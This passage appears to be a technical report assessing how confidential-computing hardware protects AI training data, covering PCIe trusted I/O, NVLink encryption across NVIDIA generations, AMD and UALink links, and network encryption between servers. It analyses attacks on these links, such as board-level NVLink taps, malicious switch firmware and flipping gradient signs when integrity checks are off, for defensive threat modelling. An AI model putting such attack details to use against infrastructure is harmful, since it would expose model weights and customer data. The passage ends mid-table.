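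Linux 6.19 added the first part of the software. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) describes the new feature as PCIe link encryption and device authentication. The developers had planned to include link encryption in this version but postpone assigning devices to confidential VMs. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption*, however, say that the new framework did not yet support device authentication. The two descriptions probably differ because the slides compare the framework, which leaves checking a device's identity to the TSM, with other patches in which Linux does the check itself.

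AMD's patches for the host came before Intel's. According to the instructions in *PCI/TSM*, from November 2025, the server's administrator turns on IDE by writing to a file called "connect". A standard Linux command for listing PCI devices should then show the link as secure at both ends. This check is useful to the operator, but a customer cannot rely on it, because the operator controls the software that produces the output. Kardashevskiy's patches for the VM followed in February 2026 as a request for comments from other developers.

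Intel's patches came later still. Xu (2026) submitted 31 of them in March in *PCI/TSM* and hoped to get them into Linux 7.1, a target he called "quite aggressive". They cover only link encryption, which Intel systems need before a VM can accept a device. Kernel maintainers merged Gao's virtual device into a development branch in May, but a reviewer was still commenting on Xu's series in July, according to a reply in *coco/tdx-host*.

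Linux 7.4 was in testing by November 2026, so newer kernels may contain more of this work. A cloud provider could also use patches that are not yet in the official kernel. For example, NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 specify a modified version of Linux 6.12 for Intel servers. The kernel version alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a server supports trusted I/O.

The GPU driver was further behind than the hardware. NVIDIA markets Blackwell as the first GPU capable of trusted I/O, but its August 2025 release notes for driver 580 describe the single-GPU confidential modes on both Hopper and Blackwell as using a "bounce buffer", another name for the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for driver 590, report that this had not changed. Verma and Drean found the same in June 2026 with driver 595.71.05, on servers with eight B300s and eight H200s. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted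 AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* still lists lower CPU-to-GPU bandwidth as a drawback of confidential mode on Blackwell, which is consistent with continued use of the staging buffer but does not prove it.

There is less public evidence about cloud services. Verma and Drean, whose company runs confidential GPU servers in production, describe trusted I/O as the next step for the technology. A customer should therefore assume that a confidential GPU service uses a staging buffer unless the provider can show otherwise.

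Customers can check part of the trusted I/O setup themselves. The VM has to lock, inspect and accept the GPU, so its kernel must support these steps and its start-up process must carry them out. If either is missing, the GPU cannot directly access private memory, even if the hardware supports it. If both are present, the customer still needs evidence from the TSM that the GPU is in the running state.

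### Links between GPUs

Trusted I/O does not protect NVLink. IDE encrypts data at the PCIe ports, but data sent over NVLink leaves the GPU through different ports. All eight GPUs in a server could use trusted I/O and still send gradients to each other in plaintext.

A server can encrypt NVLink traffic without using trusted I/O for PCIe. According to NVIDIA, HGX B200 and B300 servers support NVLink encryption among up to eight GPUs. The eight-B300 server that Verma and Drean tested still used a staging buffer for PCIe. In systems such as the GB200, the proprietary link between the CPU and GPU needs separate protection because it is not PCIe. Trusted I/O can protect a network card's connection to the CPU, but not the cable that leaves the server.

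Trusted I/O could protect data that GPUs exchange over PCIe, as they do in servers without NVLink. In one route, the first GPU writes its gradients to the VM's private memory and the second GPU reads them from there, each over its own PCIe link. The hardware would encrypt both transfers, and the CPU would encrypt the data again before storing it in memory. The data would be in plaintext only inside the two GPUs and the CPU, which are already part of the trusted computing base. Each GPU would share a key with the CPU, so the two GPUs would not need to share one with each other.

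Without trusted I/O, this route is much slower. The first GPU encrypts the gradients into a staging buffer, a CPU core decrypts and re-encrypts them under another key, and the second GPU fetches the result. In the earlier ring all-reduce, each of the eight GPUs sent 245 GB. Sending that much would take at least 16 seconds at the 15 GB/s that Verma and Drean measured from ordinary memory, compared with about two seconds at PCIe 6.0's nominal speed and a quarter of a second over NVLink.

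On the other route, the GPUs bypass the CPU and send packets to each other through a PCIe switch. Encrypting each GPU's link to the CPU would not cover this traffic. The two GPUs would need their own IDE connection, and each would have to verify that the other belonged to the same VM. The TDISP specification includes a request for setting up such a connection, but both GPUs and the software have to support it.

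NVIDIA's software did not offer the direct route in August 2025. With driver 580, Protected PCIe mode allowed direct transfers between GPUs only over NVLink. The single-GPU confidential modes allowed only one GPU per VM, so they allowed no transfers between GPUs. These included the mode for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card without NVLink.

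## What protects NVLink traffic on NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations?

On Hopper, a customer can join eight GPUs in one confidential VM only by leaving the NVLink traffic between them in plaintext. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic in hardware, and NVIDIA's drivers began to support this around the end of 2025. NVIDIA says its newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, but it has published little about how this works or which software is needed.

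### Hopper's firewall and copy engines

In confidential mode, a Hopper GPU such as the H100 reserves most of its memory as a protected region. A hardware firewall blocks direct reads and writes to this region from outside the chip, so the copy engines have to move encrypted data across the firewall.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe further restrictions. The server's management controller can get only general health information from the GPU, and the port engineers use to debug the chip is off. The performance counters are also off because they might reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

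Data inside the protected region is in plaintext, but the H100's memory is inside the chip package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory outside the package and, according to NVIDIA's notes for driver 580, encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory. The notes don't mention such encryption for the B200.

NVIDIA originally designed NVLink protection to work much like PCIe protection. According to NVIDIA's introduction to its Protected PCIe verifier, a tool that checks the machine's state, NVLink and the NVSwitch chips were outside the trust boundary. A copy engine on the sending GPU had to encrypt everything, and one on the receiving GPU had to decrypt it.

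This design slows down collectives. Normally, a program on one GPU can read or write another GPU's memory directly over NVLink, so it can add incoming gradients to its own as they arrive. With copy engines in between, the sender must write its data to memory and wait for a copy engine to encrypt and send it. The receiver must then wait for decryption before adding the gradients. These delays occur in each of the 14 rounds of sending in a ring all-reduce on eight GPUs.

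Customers seem never to have been able to use this design. A reply posted in September 2023, during early access, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)* said the software did not yet support it. A VM could contain several GPUs, but they had to work independently and could not use NVLink. That was enough to run a separate copy of a small model on each GPU, but not to train a large one across them.

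Later releases were stricter, allowing only one GPU per VM, a limit that the notes for driver 580 describe as temporary. The same driver added support for several such VMs on one server, so a provider could rent the eight GPUs on a board to eight different customers.

### Protected PCIe mode

On Hopper, NVIDIA stopped trying to encrypt NVLink for jobs that need all eight GPUs. It released Protected PCIe mode for the H100 and H200 with driver 570, and announced it on 23 April 2025, according to *Confidential Compute*, NVIDIA's list of its technical posts. In the announcement, NVIDIA lists the removal of NVLink encryption among the changes and says that it improves performance.

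In this mode, the host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips to one confidential VM. The staging buffer still protects PCIe traffic. A provider has to put all the GPUs on the board in the same mode, either this one or the single-GPU mode, so a customer who wants to connect two or four GPUs has to take all eight.

Giving one customer the whole board prevents other customers from using its switches. Assigning the switches to the customer's VM should also prevent the host's software from changing their routes during the job.

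The customer has to trust the switch chips, their firmware, the wiring, and anyone who had access to the board before or during the job. NVLink checks for transmission errors, but this does not stop deliberate tampering. An ordinary checksum uses no secret key, so an attacker who changes a packet can calculate a new checksum to match.

The mode also restricts software. According to the notes for driver 580, NCCL is the only communication library it supports, and it works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs. Programs cannot use CUDA's standard method for sharing GPU memory between processes. Profiling tools, which developers use to find out why a job is slow, do not work either.

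Newer software has not changed the trade-off for Hopper. The *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's confidential container software, which runs applications in protected environments, list Protected PCIe as the multi-GPU mode for the H100 and H200.

### Testing NVIDIA's defence of plaintext links

In another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a customer asked whether a physical attack could compromise the NVLink data. The reply confirmed that it could, but said an attacker may struggle to obtain an NVLink analyser, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. The reply added that NVIDIA had made "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" to meet customer demand.

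The scarcity of NVLink analysers is an assumption, as the reply says. PCIe analysers are common because many companies make PCIe devices and need to test them. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker might have to build the equipment. But they could buy an H100 server, send known data between its GPUs, and use the recorded signals to work out the format. They could then use the same equipment on other servers.

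This would probably deter a criminal group but not a well-funded state. An attacker who controls an NVSwitch chip does not need an analyser, because the switch already decodes the packets it forwards.

Modifying the board is a more serious obstacle, because the links run through copper traces in the circuit board and there is no cable to tap. An H100 also spreads its traffic over 18 links, so one tap would capture only about an eighteenth of it. To copy a sharded model reliably, an attacker would need to tap all 18 links of at least one GPU, which someone with a few minutes alone in the data centre is unlikely to manage.

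A supply-chain attacker has more time and could modify the board at the factory or during a repair. Because the GPUs are separate modules that plug into the board, a thin device between a module and its socket might capture the traffic without changes to the board. The device would have to carry signals of about 100 gigabits per second on each lane without corrupting them.

Customers might notice a clumsy tap on an NVLink connection, but this is not a reliable defense. NVLink resends damaged packets, so a small disturbance would probably slow the job without corrupting its results. To detect the tap, a customer would have to know how fast the job should run and suspect an attack rather than a loose connector or a failing chip. The lack of profiling tools makes this harder. The attacker may already have copied the weights by the time anyone investigates.

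These arguments apply only to taps on the wires. Malicious switch firmware could read and alter the traffic without disturbing any signal. Protected PCIe mode therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can tamper with the switches. It suits customers who trust the provider's hardware and physical security but not its host software.

### Encryption in Blackwell's NVLink hardware

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*, also on NVIDIA's forum, a reply says that the encryption runs at or near the full speed of the link. A program can write directly to another GPU's memory as usual, because the hardware encrypts the data on its way out and the receiving GPU decrypts it. The copy engines no longer have to handle the encryption.

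NVIDIA advertised encrypted NVLink before customers could use it. In August 2025, its white paper listed encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs among the modes it "currently supports". But according to the release notes for driver 580, from the same month, a VM could still use only one Blackwell GPU. A customer reported on the forum that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and was told that support would come in a later release.

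It seems to have arrived with driver 590. A later post in that thread reports "working 8 GPU B200 systems with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption", but does not explain how the customer checked the encryption. An unofficial copy of NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* lists multi-GPU mode as supported on the B200 and gives 7 January 2026 as the date NVIDIA added Blackwell.

The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had deployed B200 servers with encrypted NVLink traffic for production use. Its press release describes the deployment as verified but gives no test results. In July, NVIDIA said that both the B200 and B300 supported NVLink encryption, and published tests on a B300 server with driver 595.71.05, dated 28 April 2026 (NVIDIA, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*).

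It is less clear how a provider can divide the eight GPUs. NVIDIA says a VM can have "up to eight", which implies smaller groups are possible, but neither the white paper nor the July post lists the permitted sizes. If two customers each had four GPUs on the same board, their traffic might pass through the same switch chips. The provider would need to configure the switches to keep the groups apart, and encryption would protect the data if that configuration failed. A customer who wants fewer than eight GPUs should ask which groupings NVIDIA supports with the provider's exact driver and firmware.

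### What NVIDIA has not published

IDE, which encrypts PCIe links, is a published standard, so outside researchers can look for flaws in its design without the hardware. NVIDIA has not published an equivalent specification for NVLink encryption. Its white paper says that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so the paper's statement that the GPU uses 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out cannot be true of every mode. Blackwell's NVLink probably uses AES-GCM, but the security of the link also depends on how NVIDIA uses the cipher.

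As with IDE, the switches have to read each encrypted packet's destination, so an eavesdropper can probably tell which GPUs are communicating and how much data they exchange. If the authentication tag does not cover the memory address, an attacker might also be able to redirect a genuine packet to the wrong place in memory.

A standard 16-byte tag on a packet carrying 256 bytes would also add about 6% to the traffic. NVIDIA could reduce this overhead by using shorter tags, which are easier to guess, or by sharing one tag across several packets.

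NVIDIA has not explained how the GPUs obtain their keys. The driver inside the VM could create the keys and send them to each GPU through its existing encrypted sessions, without exposing them to the host. Alternatively, the GPUs could negotiate keys with each other through the switches. They would then have to verify each other's identity, or a malicious switch could negotiate a separate key with each GPU and read all traffic between them.

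It is also unclear whether data stays encrypted all the way from one GPU to another, or whether each switch decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next link. The phrase "NVLink encryption" could describe either design. In the second, a tap on the wires captures only ciphertext, but the switch sees plaintext and remains in the trusted computing base. Separate keys for each pair of GPUs, which Gu and colleagues consider necessary, would remove the switches from the trusted computing base.

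Link errors create another risk. If a packet arrives damaged, the sender can safely transmit the same ciphertext again, but if it encrypts different data with the same key and IV, an eavesdropper can compare the two packets. The GPU also needs a rule for packets that fail the tag check. Stopping the job after one failure would let anyone who can disturb the link halt training, while allowing unlimited retries would give an attacker more chances to guess a valid tag. NVIDIA has not said which rule it uses.

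### Counters and keys at NVLink speed

AES-GCM must never use the same IV twice with one key, and NVLink is fast enough to use up a small counter almost immediately. A B200 has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, so it can send 900 GB/s. NVIDIA has not published the packet size. Assume for illustration that each packet carries 256 bytes and uses one IV. The GPU then sends about 3.5 billion packets per second, and a counter runs out after

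2³² × 256 bytes / 900 GB/s ≈ 1.2 seconds

if it has 32 bits, or

2⁶⁴ × 256 bytes / 900 GB/s ≈ 166 years

if it has 64 bits. A 32-bit counter would need a new key every second. Giving each of the seven other GPUs its own key and counter would help only slightly. If the traffic were spread evenly, each counter would last about nine seconds.

Choosing IVs at random would not solve the problem. Although there are 2⁹⁶ possible IVs, the number of pairs that could match grows with the square of the number of packets. At this speed, the chance that two packets encrypted under the same key share an IV is about 0.1% after an hour and 44% after a day. A 64-bit counter that is never reset would not repeat until long after the machine stopped working.

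The realistic danger is again a reset, such as a link restarting after an error. If an old packet contains gradients and a new packet encrypted with the same key and IV contains only zeros, combining their ciphertexts reveals the gradients. Zeros are common in training because software often pads data to a fixed size. To prevent this, the GPUs must either preserve the counter through a restart or agree on a new key.

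Replacing keys regularly is useful even if the counter never repeats. It limits how much recorded traffic an attacker can decrypt with one stolen key. It also maintains the safety margin of AES, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. As one key encrypts more blocks, the output becomes slightly easier to distinguish from random data. For n blocks, the attacker's advantage is at most about

n² / 2¹²⁹

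At 900 GB/s under a single key, this bound reaches one in 2³² (about one in four billion) after roughly two hours. The attacker still could not read the gradients at that point, but a cautious designer would change the key long before the end of a training run that lasts several weeks.

The white paper says that NVIDIA's software can replace keys automatically, but the notes for driver 580, from the same month, say that Blackwell's single-GPU mode does not support this. Both statements concern traffic between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA has not said how often NVLink keys change, or whether they change during a job.

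### Why encryption conflicts with multicast

NVSwitch chips can copy data as well as add up gradients with SHARP. With multicast, a GPU sends one packet and the switch delivers a copy to every GPU in a group. In the earlier example, each GPU sends 245 GB in a ring all-reduce. It could instead send about 158 GB by sending its 140 GB of gradients once for the switches to add up, then 17.5 GB of finished sums for the switches to copy to the other GPUs.

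Encryption between pairs of GPUs prevents the switch from doing either job. If a GPU shares a different key with each of the others, only one of them can decrypt any given packet, so copies are useless to the rest. A key shared by the whole group would make multicast possible, but each GPU would need its own range of IVs to avoid repeats, and any GPU could forge packets from any other.

Adding gradients inside the switch is a bigger problem, because the sum of two AES-GCM ciphertexts does not decrypt to the sum of the original numbers. The switch would need the keys, which would put it back in the trusted computing base. This is an inference from how AES-GCM works, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it as the reason for any restriction.

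On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode does not support the functions that programs use to set up multicast groups, according to the notes for driver 580. Encryption cannot explain this restriction, because NVLink traffic is in plaintext in this mode and the customer already has to trust the switches. NVIDIA gives no reason for it, and may simply not have adapted the software.

The evidence for Blackwell is only indirect. In its July 2026 tests, NVIDIA ran the unencrypted baseline in SGLang, a program for running language models, with the symmetric memory option turned off. This option speeds up collectives and can use multicast. NVIDIA may have turned it off because confidential mode could not use it, but it does not explain the choice in its post. Customers can check NCCL's detailed start-up log to see whether multicast is available.

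### Racks of 72 GPUs

The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each have 72 Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs and switches sit in separate trays, connected by cables at the back of the rack. Tapping these connections may still be difficult, but an attacker would not have to modify a circuit board. NVIDIA's argument for leaving links unencrypted would therefore be weaker here than for an eight-GPU server.

NVIDIA has not clearly stated that customers can encrypt NVLink traffic across these racks. Its white paper requires an Intel or AMD processor with TDX or SEV, but the racks use NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPU. The July 2026 post names eight-GPU servers and the RTX PRO 6000 but not the racks, which are also missing from the deployment guide's list of supported Blackwell systems.

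Other sources suggest that some support exists or is planned. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether the GB200 lacked confidential computing support, as does the GB10, a small chip with an Arm CPU and a Blackwell GPU. The reply said that the limitation was specific to the GB10. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, promotes the GB300 NVL72 together with NVIDIA's confidential computing.

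But WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, which reproduces NVIDIA's text, says Rubin provides "the first rack-scale trusted execution environment". This implies that Blackwell racks do not protect all 72 GPUs as one system, even if the individual GPUs support confidential computing.

A provider may instead divide a rack into NVLink partitions, which control which GPUs can exchange data. NVIDIA's *Version 582.16(Windows)* introduces two ways of managing them, multi-tenancy mode and trusted mode. Partitions can keep customers apart if the provider configures them correctly, but they do not encrypt traffic, so someone who taps a cable or controls a switch can still read it.

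NVIDIA announced its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that the rack "encrypts every bus" across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Partners were due to start selling it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

In December 2026, NVIDIA's confidential computing page described a single security domain covering the rack's GPUs, CPUs and interconnects. It said that NVLink and NVLink-C2C, the link between each CPU and its GPUs, make this possible with little loss of speed. NVIDIA's page for the Vera Rubin platform says the protection covers the whole rack. Neither page gives a release date for the feature or names the driver that enables it. The dates above come from the trade press.

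A protected domain of 72 GPUs also differs from one confidential VM with 72 GPUs, because the CPUs are in separate trays, each of which normally runs its own operating system. A job that uses the whole rack would therefore need several confidential machines that verify each other and agree on keys. NVIDIA has not explained how this works, or whether several customers can share a rack without trusting one another. The higher speed would also use up a packet counter sooner. VentureBeat lists 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per Rubin GPU, at which a 32-bit counter would run out in 0.6 seconds with 256-byte packets.

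NVIDIA also offers a mode called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which the customer runs software on a dedicated server without a hypervisor. NVIDIA says this keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary because AI developers control and verify the environment themselves. Removing the hypervisor eliminates one way for the provider to attack. But the provider still has physical access to the machine and may control its firmware and management controller, so the customer needs evidence that these cannot reach the data.

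The same page recommends the mode for on-premises use in one place and for cloud infrastructure in another. It presents the mode as a current product but does not specify which servers support it or whether it encrypts NVLink. Until NVIDIA publishes these details, the mode's name alone is not evidence that the links between GPUs are secure.

### Protection by generation

| System and mode | Links encrypted | Maximum GPUs | Does the customer have to trust the switches? | Software status in late 2026 |
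|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | PCIe data, through a staging buffer; NVLink unused | 1 per VM | No | Early access in July 2023, general release in April 2024 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | PCIe data, through a staging buffer; NVLink in plaintext | 8 per VM | Yes | Released in April 2025 with driver 570 |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | PCIe data, through a staging buffer; NVLink in hardware | 8 per VM | Not if encryption runs from GPU to GPU, which NVIDIA has not documented | Single-GPU B200 mode released by August 2025; multi-GPU B200 mode listed by January 2026; NVIDIA confirmed B300 support by July 2026 |
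| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | No clear statement from NVIDIA | Not stated for confidential use | Not stated | No confirmed release of rack-scale protection |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVLink and NVLink-C2C, according to NVIDIA | 72 per rack, probably across several machines | Not stated | Announced in January 2026; no published driver version or release date for the feature |

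## What protects links other than NVLink, including the network between servers?

NVLink encryption covers only NVIDIA GPUs, and on Blackwell NVIDIA has confirmed it only within a single eight-GPU server. AMD, Google and Amazon connect their chips with other links. With any vendor's chips, a job that needs more chips than these links can connect also has to send data over a network.

AMD has built encryption hardware into its newest GPU links, and the UALink standard specifies encryption for future chips. The network between servers is less well protected. A Blackwell GPU in confidential computing mode apparently cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so gradients pass through CPU memory, and the customer has to encrypt them again before they leave the server.

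### AMD's Infinity Fabric

AMD connects its GPUs with a link called Infinity Fabric. In a server with eight MI355X GPUs, AMD's 2025 generation, each GPU has a direct link to the other seven. AMD claims in its data sheet that these GPUs "encrypt high-speed GPU communication". The data sheet does not specify the cipher, the source of the keys, or the driver that turns the encryption on, so the claim is weak evidence that any particular rented server encrypts its links.

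AMD's direct connections have a security advantage over NVSwitch because no switch handles the traffic, so the customer doesn't have to trust switch firmware. Encryption also doesn't disable any switch features for AMD, since its GPUs have to add up the gradients themselves anyway.

AMD launched the next generation, the MI400 series, in 2026. Its Helios rack connects 72 MI455X GPUs through 12 Ethernet switches, with copper cables at the back of the rack. Each GPU can send 1.8 TB/s. According to AMD's white paper on the chip, a cryptographic unit in each GPU's link interface "optionally" encrypts this traffic with AES-256-GCM. AMD's launch announcement (2026) also lists encrypted links between GPUs among the series' features. Neither document names the driver or firmware that a customer would need to use the encryption.

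SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI* reports that the switches use Broadcom chips. If the encryption runs all the way from one GPU to another, the customer does not have to trust those chips or the computers that manage them. The position of the cryptographic unit suggests this design, but AMD does not confirm it in the white paper.

AMD gave more detail at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a slide on confidential computing across the rack's CPUs, GPUs and network cards, with encryption on every link and fast key replacement. According to a footnote on the slide, a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees on the current MI455X, but data and models stay confidential.

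This exception is serious because, according to AMD's white paper, a VM does not need to trust the host's operating system. Together, the two statements suggest that the operator cannot steal the model but may be able to interfere with its training. ServeTheHome does not list the affected guarantees, so the flaw could be minor or could let the operator alter gradients. Customers worried about sabotage would need to ask AMD which guarantees are affected.

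### The UALink standard

UALink is an open standard for connecting up to 1,024 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) through switches. It is easy to confuse with UALoE, AMD's name for the links between GPUs in a Helios rack. AMD says that UALoE uses the Infinity Fabric protocol, and SemiAnalysis reports that UALoE is just a new name for AMD's "Infinity Fabric over Ethernet". The security features in the UALink specification therefore may not apply to Helios.

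UALink's developers at first left security to other layers of the system, according to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*. They added a feature called UALinkSec in later drafts. Kalyanasundharam (2025) writes in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* that UALinkSec is meant to protect traffic from anyone who attaches a device to the wires. On systems with confidential computing, it should also protect traffic from the infrastructure provider and other customers.

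UALinkSec can encrypt both the requests accelerators send each other and the responses. The customer's confidential VM configures it, and a diagram in the paper shows the encryption running from one accelerator to the other, past the switch. These are two of the points NVIDIA has left unclear for NVLink. Readers must accept an evaluation agreement to download the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025), which contains the details.

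UALinkSec always encrypts data when it is on, but integrity and replay protection are optional. Turning them off would be dangerous for training. The cipher is AES-GCM, according to the product page for Secure-IC's *UALinkSec Engine*, an encryption block that chip designers can license. Without authentication tags, an attacker can flip chosen bits of the encrypted data. The first bit of a BF16 number is its sign, so an attacker who knows where the gradients are in a packet could flip the sign of every one without decrypting them.

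By April 2026, UALinkSec was specified but not available to customers. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* reports that the consortium released version 2.0 well before any version 1 hardware reached the market. Version 2.0 adds in-network compute, which lets the interconnect do some calculations, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026). Because switches cannot add up encrypted gradients, customers may have to choose between in-network compute and end-to-end encryption, unless version 2.0 gives the switches keys.

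### TPUs and Trainium

Google connects its TPUs with a link called ICI, and Amazon connects its Trainium chips with NeuronLink. Both companies helped develop UALink as consortium members, but this does not show that their current chips use it or its encryption. The protection of ICI and NeuronLink remains unconfirmed. A customer should treat both as unencrypted unless the provider documents encryption for the exact chip and service.

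TPUs in a large group forward data for one another, so encrypting each link separately would leave plaintext inside every chip along the route. This matters less if one customer has all of those chips.

A harder problem is that Google and Amazon design their own chips and also run the data centres that use them. When a customer rents an NVIDIA or AMD GPU, the chip maker vouches for the hardware and a separate company operates it. If Google or Amazon signed an attestation report for its own chip, the customer would be relying on the operator's word about a system meant to protect the customer from the operator. Encrypting the links would not reduce this problem, but an outside audit could.

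### Why gradients take a detour through the CPU

In an ordinary cluster, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly over PCIe. The card sends the data to another server's network card, which writes it directly into the memory of a GPU there.

Asad and Grunseid report that turning on confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely on their B200 system. They did not test transfers between servers, but the restriction is consistent with how the protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that a confidential VM treats input and output devices, including network cards, as untrusted. The operator controls the network card, so giving the card direct access to protected GPU memory would expose the gradients to the operator in plaintext.

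A securely configured job therefore sends its gradients by a longer route:

1. The first GPU encrypts the gradients and writes them to the staging buffer.
2. A CPU core decrypts them into the VM's private memory.
3. Software in the VM encrypts them again for the network and puts the ciphertext in shared memory.
4. The network card reads the ciphertext and sends it to the card in the other server, which writes it to shared memory there.
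5. Software in the second VM decrypts the gradients, and a CPU core encrypts them again for the second GPU.
6. The second GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it.

The data goes through three rounds of encryption and decryption, and CPU cores do four of the six operations.

Customers can easily overlook step 3. NVIDIA's driver encrypts data between the GPU and the VM, but it does not control what the VM does with the data next. If the training software sends plaintext to the network, the operating system will copy it into shared memory for the card to read, where anyone who controls the host can copy it too. The job would still run normally, and the GPU would still pass attestation.

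The detour is also slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large transfers between the VM and one GPU, and only 3.5 GB/s from the VM to the GPU in another test, while a 400-gigabit network card can send 50 GB/s. More CPU threads did not help, because the driver runs the encryption for each GPU on about one core at a time.

### Four ways to encrypt the network

A customer or operator can encrypt the traffic in the VM, on the network card, or separately on each cable. A fourth option is to bring the card into the VM's protected domain. The table compares the four options, assuming the data reaches the card through CPU memory.

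| Method | Where is there plaintext outside the GPUs? | Who holds the keys? | Can network switches add up gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software encryption in the confidential VM | Inside the CPU | The customer's VMs | No |
| IPsec or PSP on the network card | Inside the CPU, in shared memory, on PCIe and in the card | The cards, usually under the operator's control | No |
| MACsec on each cable | All of the above, and in every switch on the route | The cards and switches, under the operator's control | Yes, if they support it |
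| Card admitted through trusted I/O, with IPsec or PSP on the cable | Inside the CPU and the card | The cards and, if the design allows it, the customer's VMs | No |

**Software encryption** is the only one of these methods that both hides the data from the operator and works without the operator's help. For ordinary network connections, the VM can use standard tools such as TLS, the protocol that protects websites. RDMA bypasses the operating system, so the communication library has to encrypt each block of data before passing it to the network card. The operator can still see how much data each server sends and when.

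The extra encryption need not be the slowest step. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core could encrypt about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, more than the 10 GB/s that reached the VM from each GPU. One core per GPU for sending and another for receiving should keep up, but an eight-GPU server would then need 16 extra cores.

**IPsec and PSP** move encryption to the network card. IPsec is a long-established standard for encrypting internet traffic, and Google designed PSP so that cards could encrypt very large numbers of connections. The sending card encrypts each packet and the receiving card decrypts it, so someone who taps a cable or compromises a switch can't read the contents. But a host administrator can read the data in shared memory before the card encrypts it, so a customer who distrusts the operator still needs encryption in the VM.

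NVIDIA protects messages between the CPU and GPU against replay with matching counters, which reject any message that arrives out of order. Network cards need a different defence because networks lose packets and may also deliver them out of order. ServeTheHome reports, for example, that AMD's newest card can spread one transfer over several routes. IPsec gives each packet a sequence number, and the receiver accepts recent numbers in any order but rejects any that it has already seen or that are too old.

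The number of keys can also become a problem. With a separate key for each pair, 64 network cards would need 2,016 keys. Broadcom (2026) lists group keys for Ultra Ethernet, a newer network standard for AI clusters, alongside MACsec and PSP. Group keys are simpler to manage, but one compromised card can expose the whole group's traffic.

**MACsec** encrypts Ethernet traffic between two directly connected ports. A switch decrypts each packet when it arrives and encrypts it again before sending it on, so data is protected on the cables but is in plaintext inside every switch. MACsec suits an operator that wants to keep outsiders from reading its traffic, but it doesn't protect a customer from that operator.

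MACsec is the only method in the table that still lets the switches add up gradients. This advantage is limited in practice because NVIDIA designed SHARP, its feature for adding them up in the network, for InfiniBand, and MACsec works only on Ethernet. IPsec and PSP encrypt internet-protocol packets, so they do not suit native InfiniBand traffic either. On an InfiniBand cluster, a customer may have to rely on software in the VM to protect this traffic.

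The same conflict already arises inside Blackwell servers. Verma and Drean report that confidential mode turns off multicast and addition in the NVSwitch chips because the switches are outside the trust boundary.

In theory, a switch could add up numbers that it cannot read. Each GPU would convert its gradients to integers and add a random number to each one, with the random numbers chosen to cancel out across the group. The switch would receive only random-looking values but still calculate the correct total. This would keep the gradients secret, but a malicious switch could still return a false total, so the GPUs would need a way to check the result.

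**Trusted I/O** could let the VM verify a network card and give it access to private memory, so the card would no longer need plaintext in shared memory. The card would still have to encrypt traffic on the cable, preferably with keys from the customer's VM. Its hardware and firmware would become part of the trusted computing base.

Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to work in confidential mode once both the GPU and the network card support trusted I/O. The gradients could then skip the CPU, but the GPU and the card would need their own encrypted connection. They say the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

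AMD has announced many of the parts needed to protect these links. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* says EPYC 9005 processors can extend a VM's protection to devices, depending on the platform and the device. AMD's white paper on the MI455X says its network cards also support trusted I/O. But the network cards in a Helios rack connect directly to the GPUs over UALink instead of PCIe, so the PCIe security standards do not cover that connection. The link encryption AMD described at Hot Chips may protect it. Customers would still need to know which software enables the encryption and whether their VM controls the keys.

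### A 64-GPU job on eight servers

Suppose a customer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on 64 B200s. The job uses eight servers, each with one confidential VM, eight GPUs and a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU. Tensor parallelism splits the model across the eight GPUs in each server, which gives each GPU 17.5 GB of gradients. The job uses data parallelism between servers, so each GPU averages its gradients with those of the seven GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other servers.

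In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends

2 × 7/8 × 17.5 ≈ 31 GB

over the network per training step. This would take about 0.6 seconds at the network card's full speed. At 10 GB/s, the detour through the CPU takes about 3 seconds, or 6 if sending and receiving have to share one core. Training software can hide some of this delay by sending the first gradients while it is still computing the rest.

| Hop | What crosses it | Protection on a 2026 Blackwell system |
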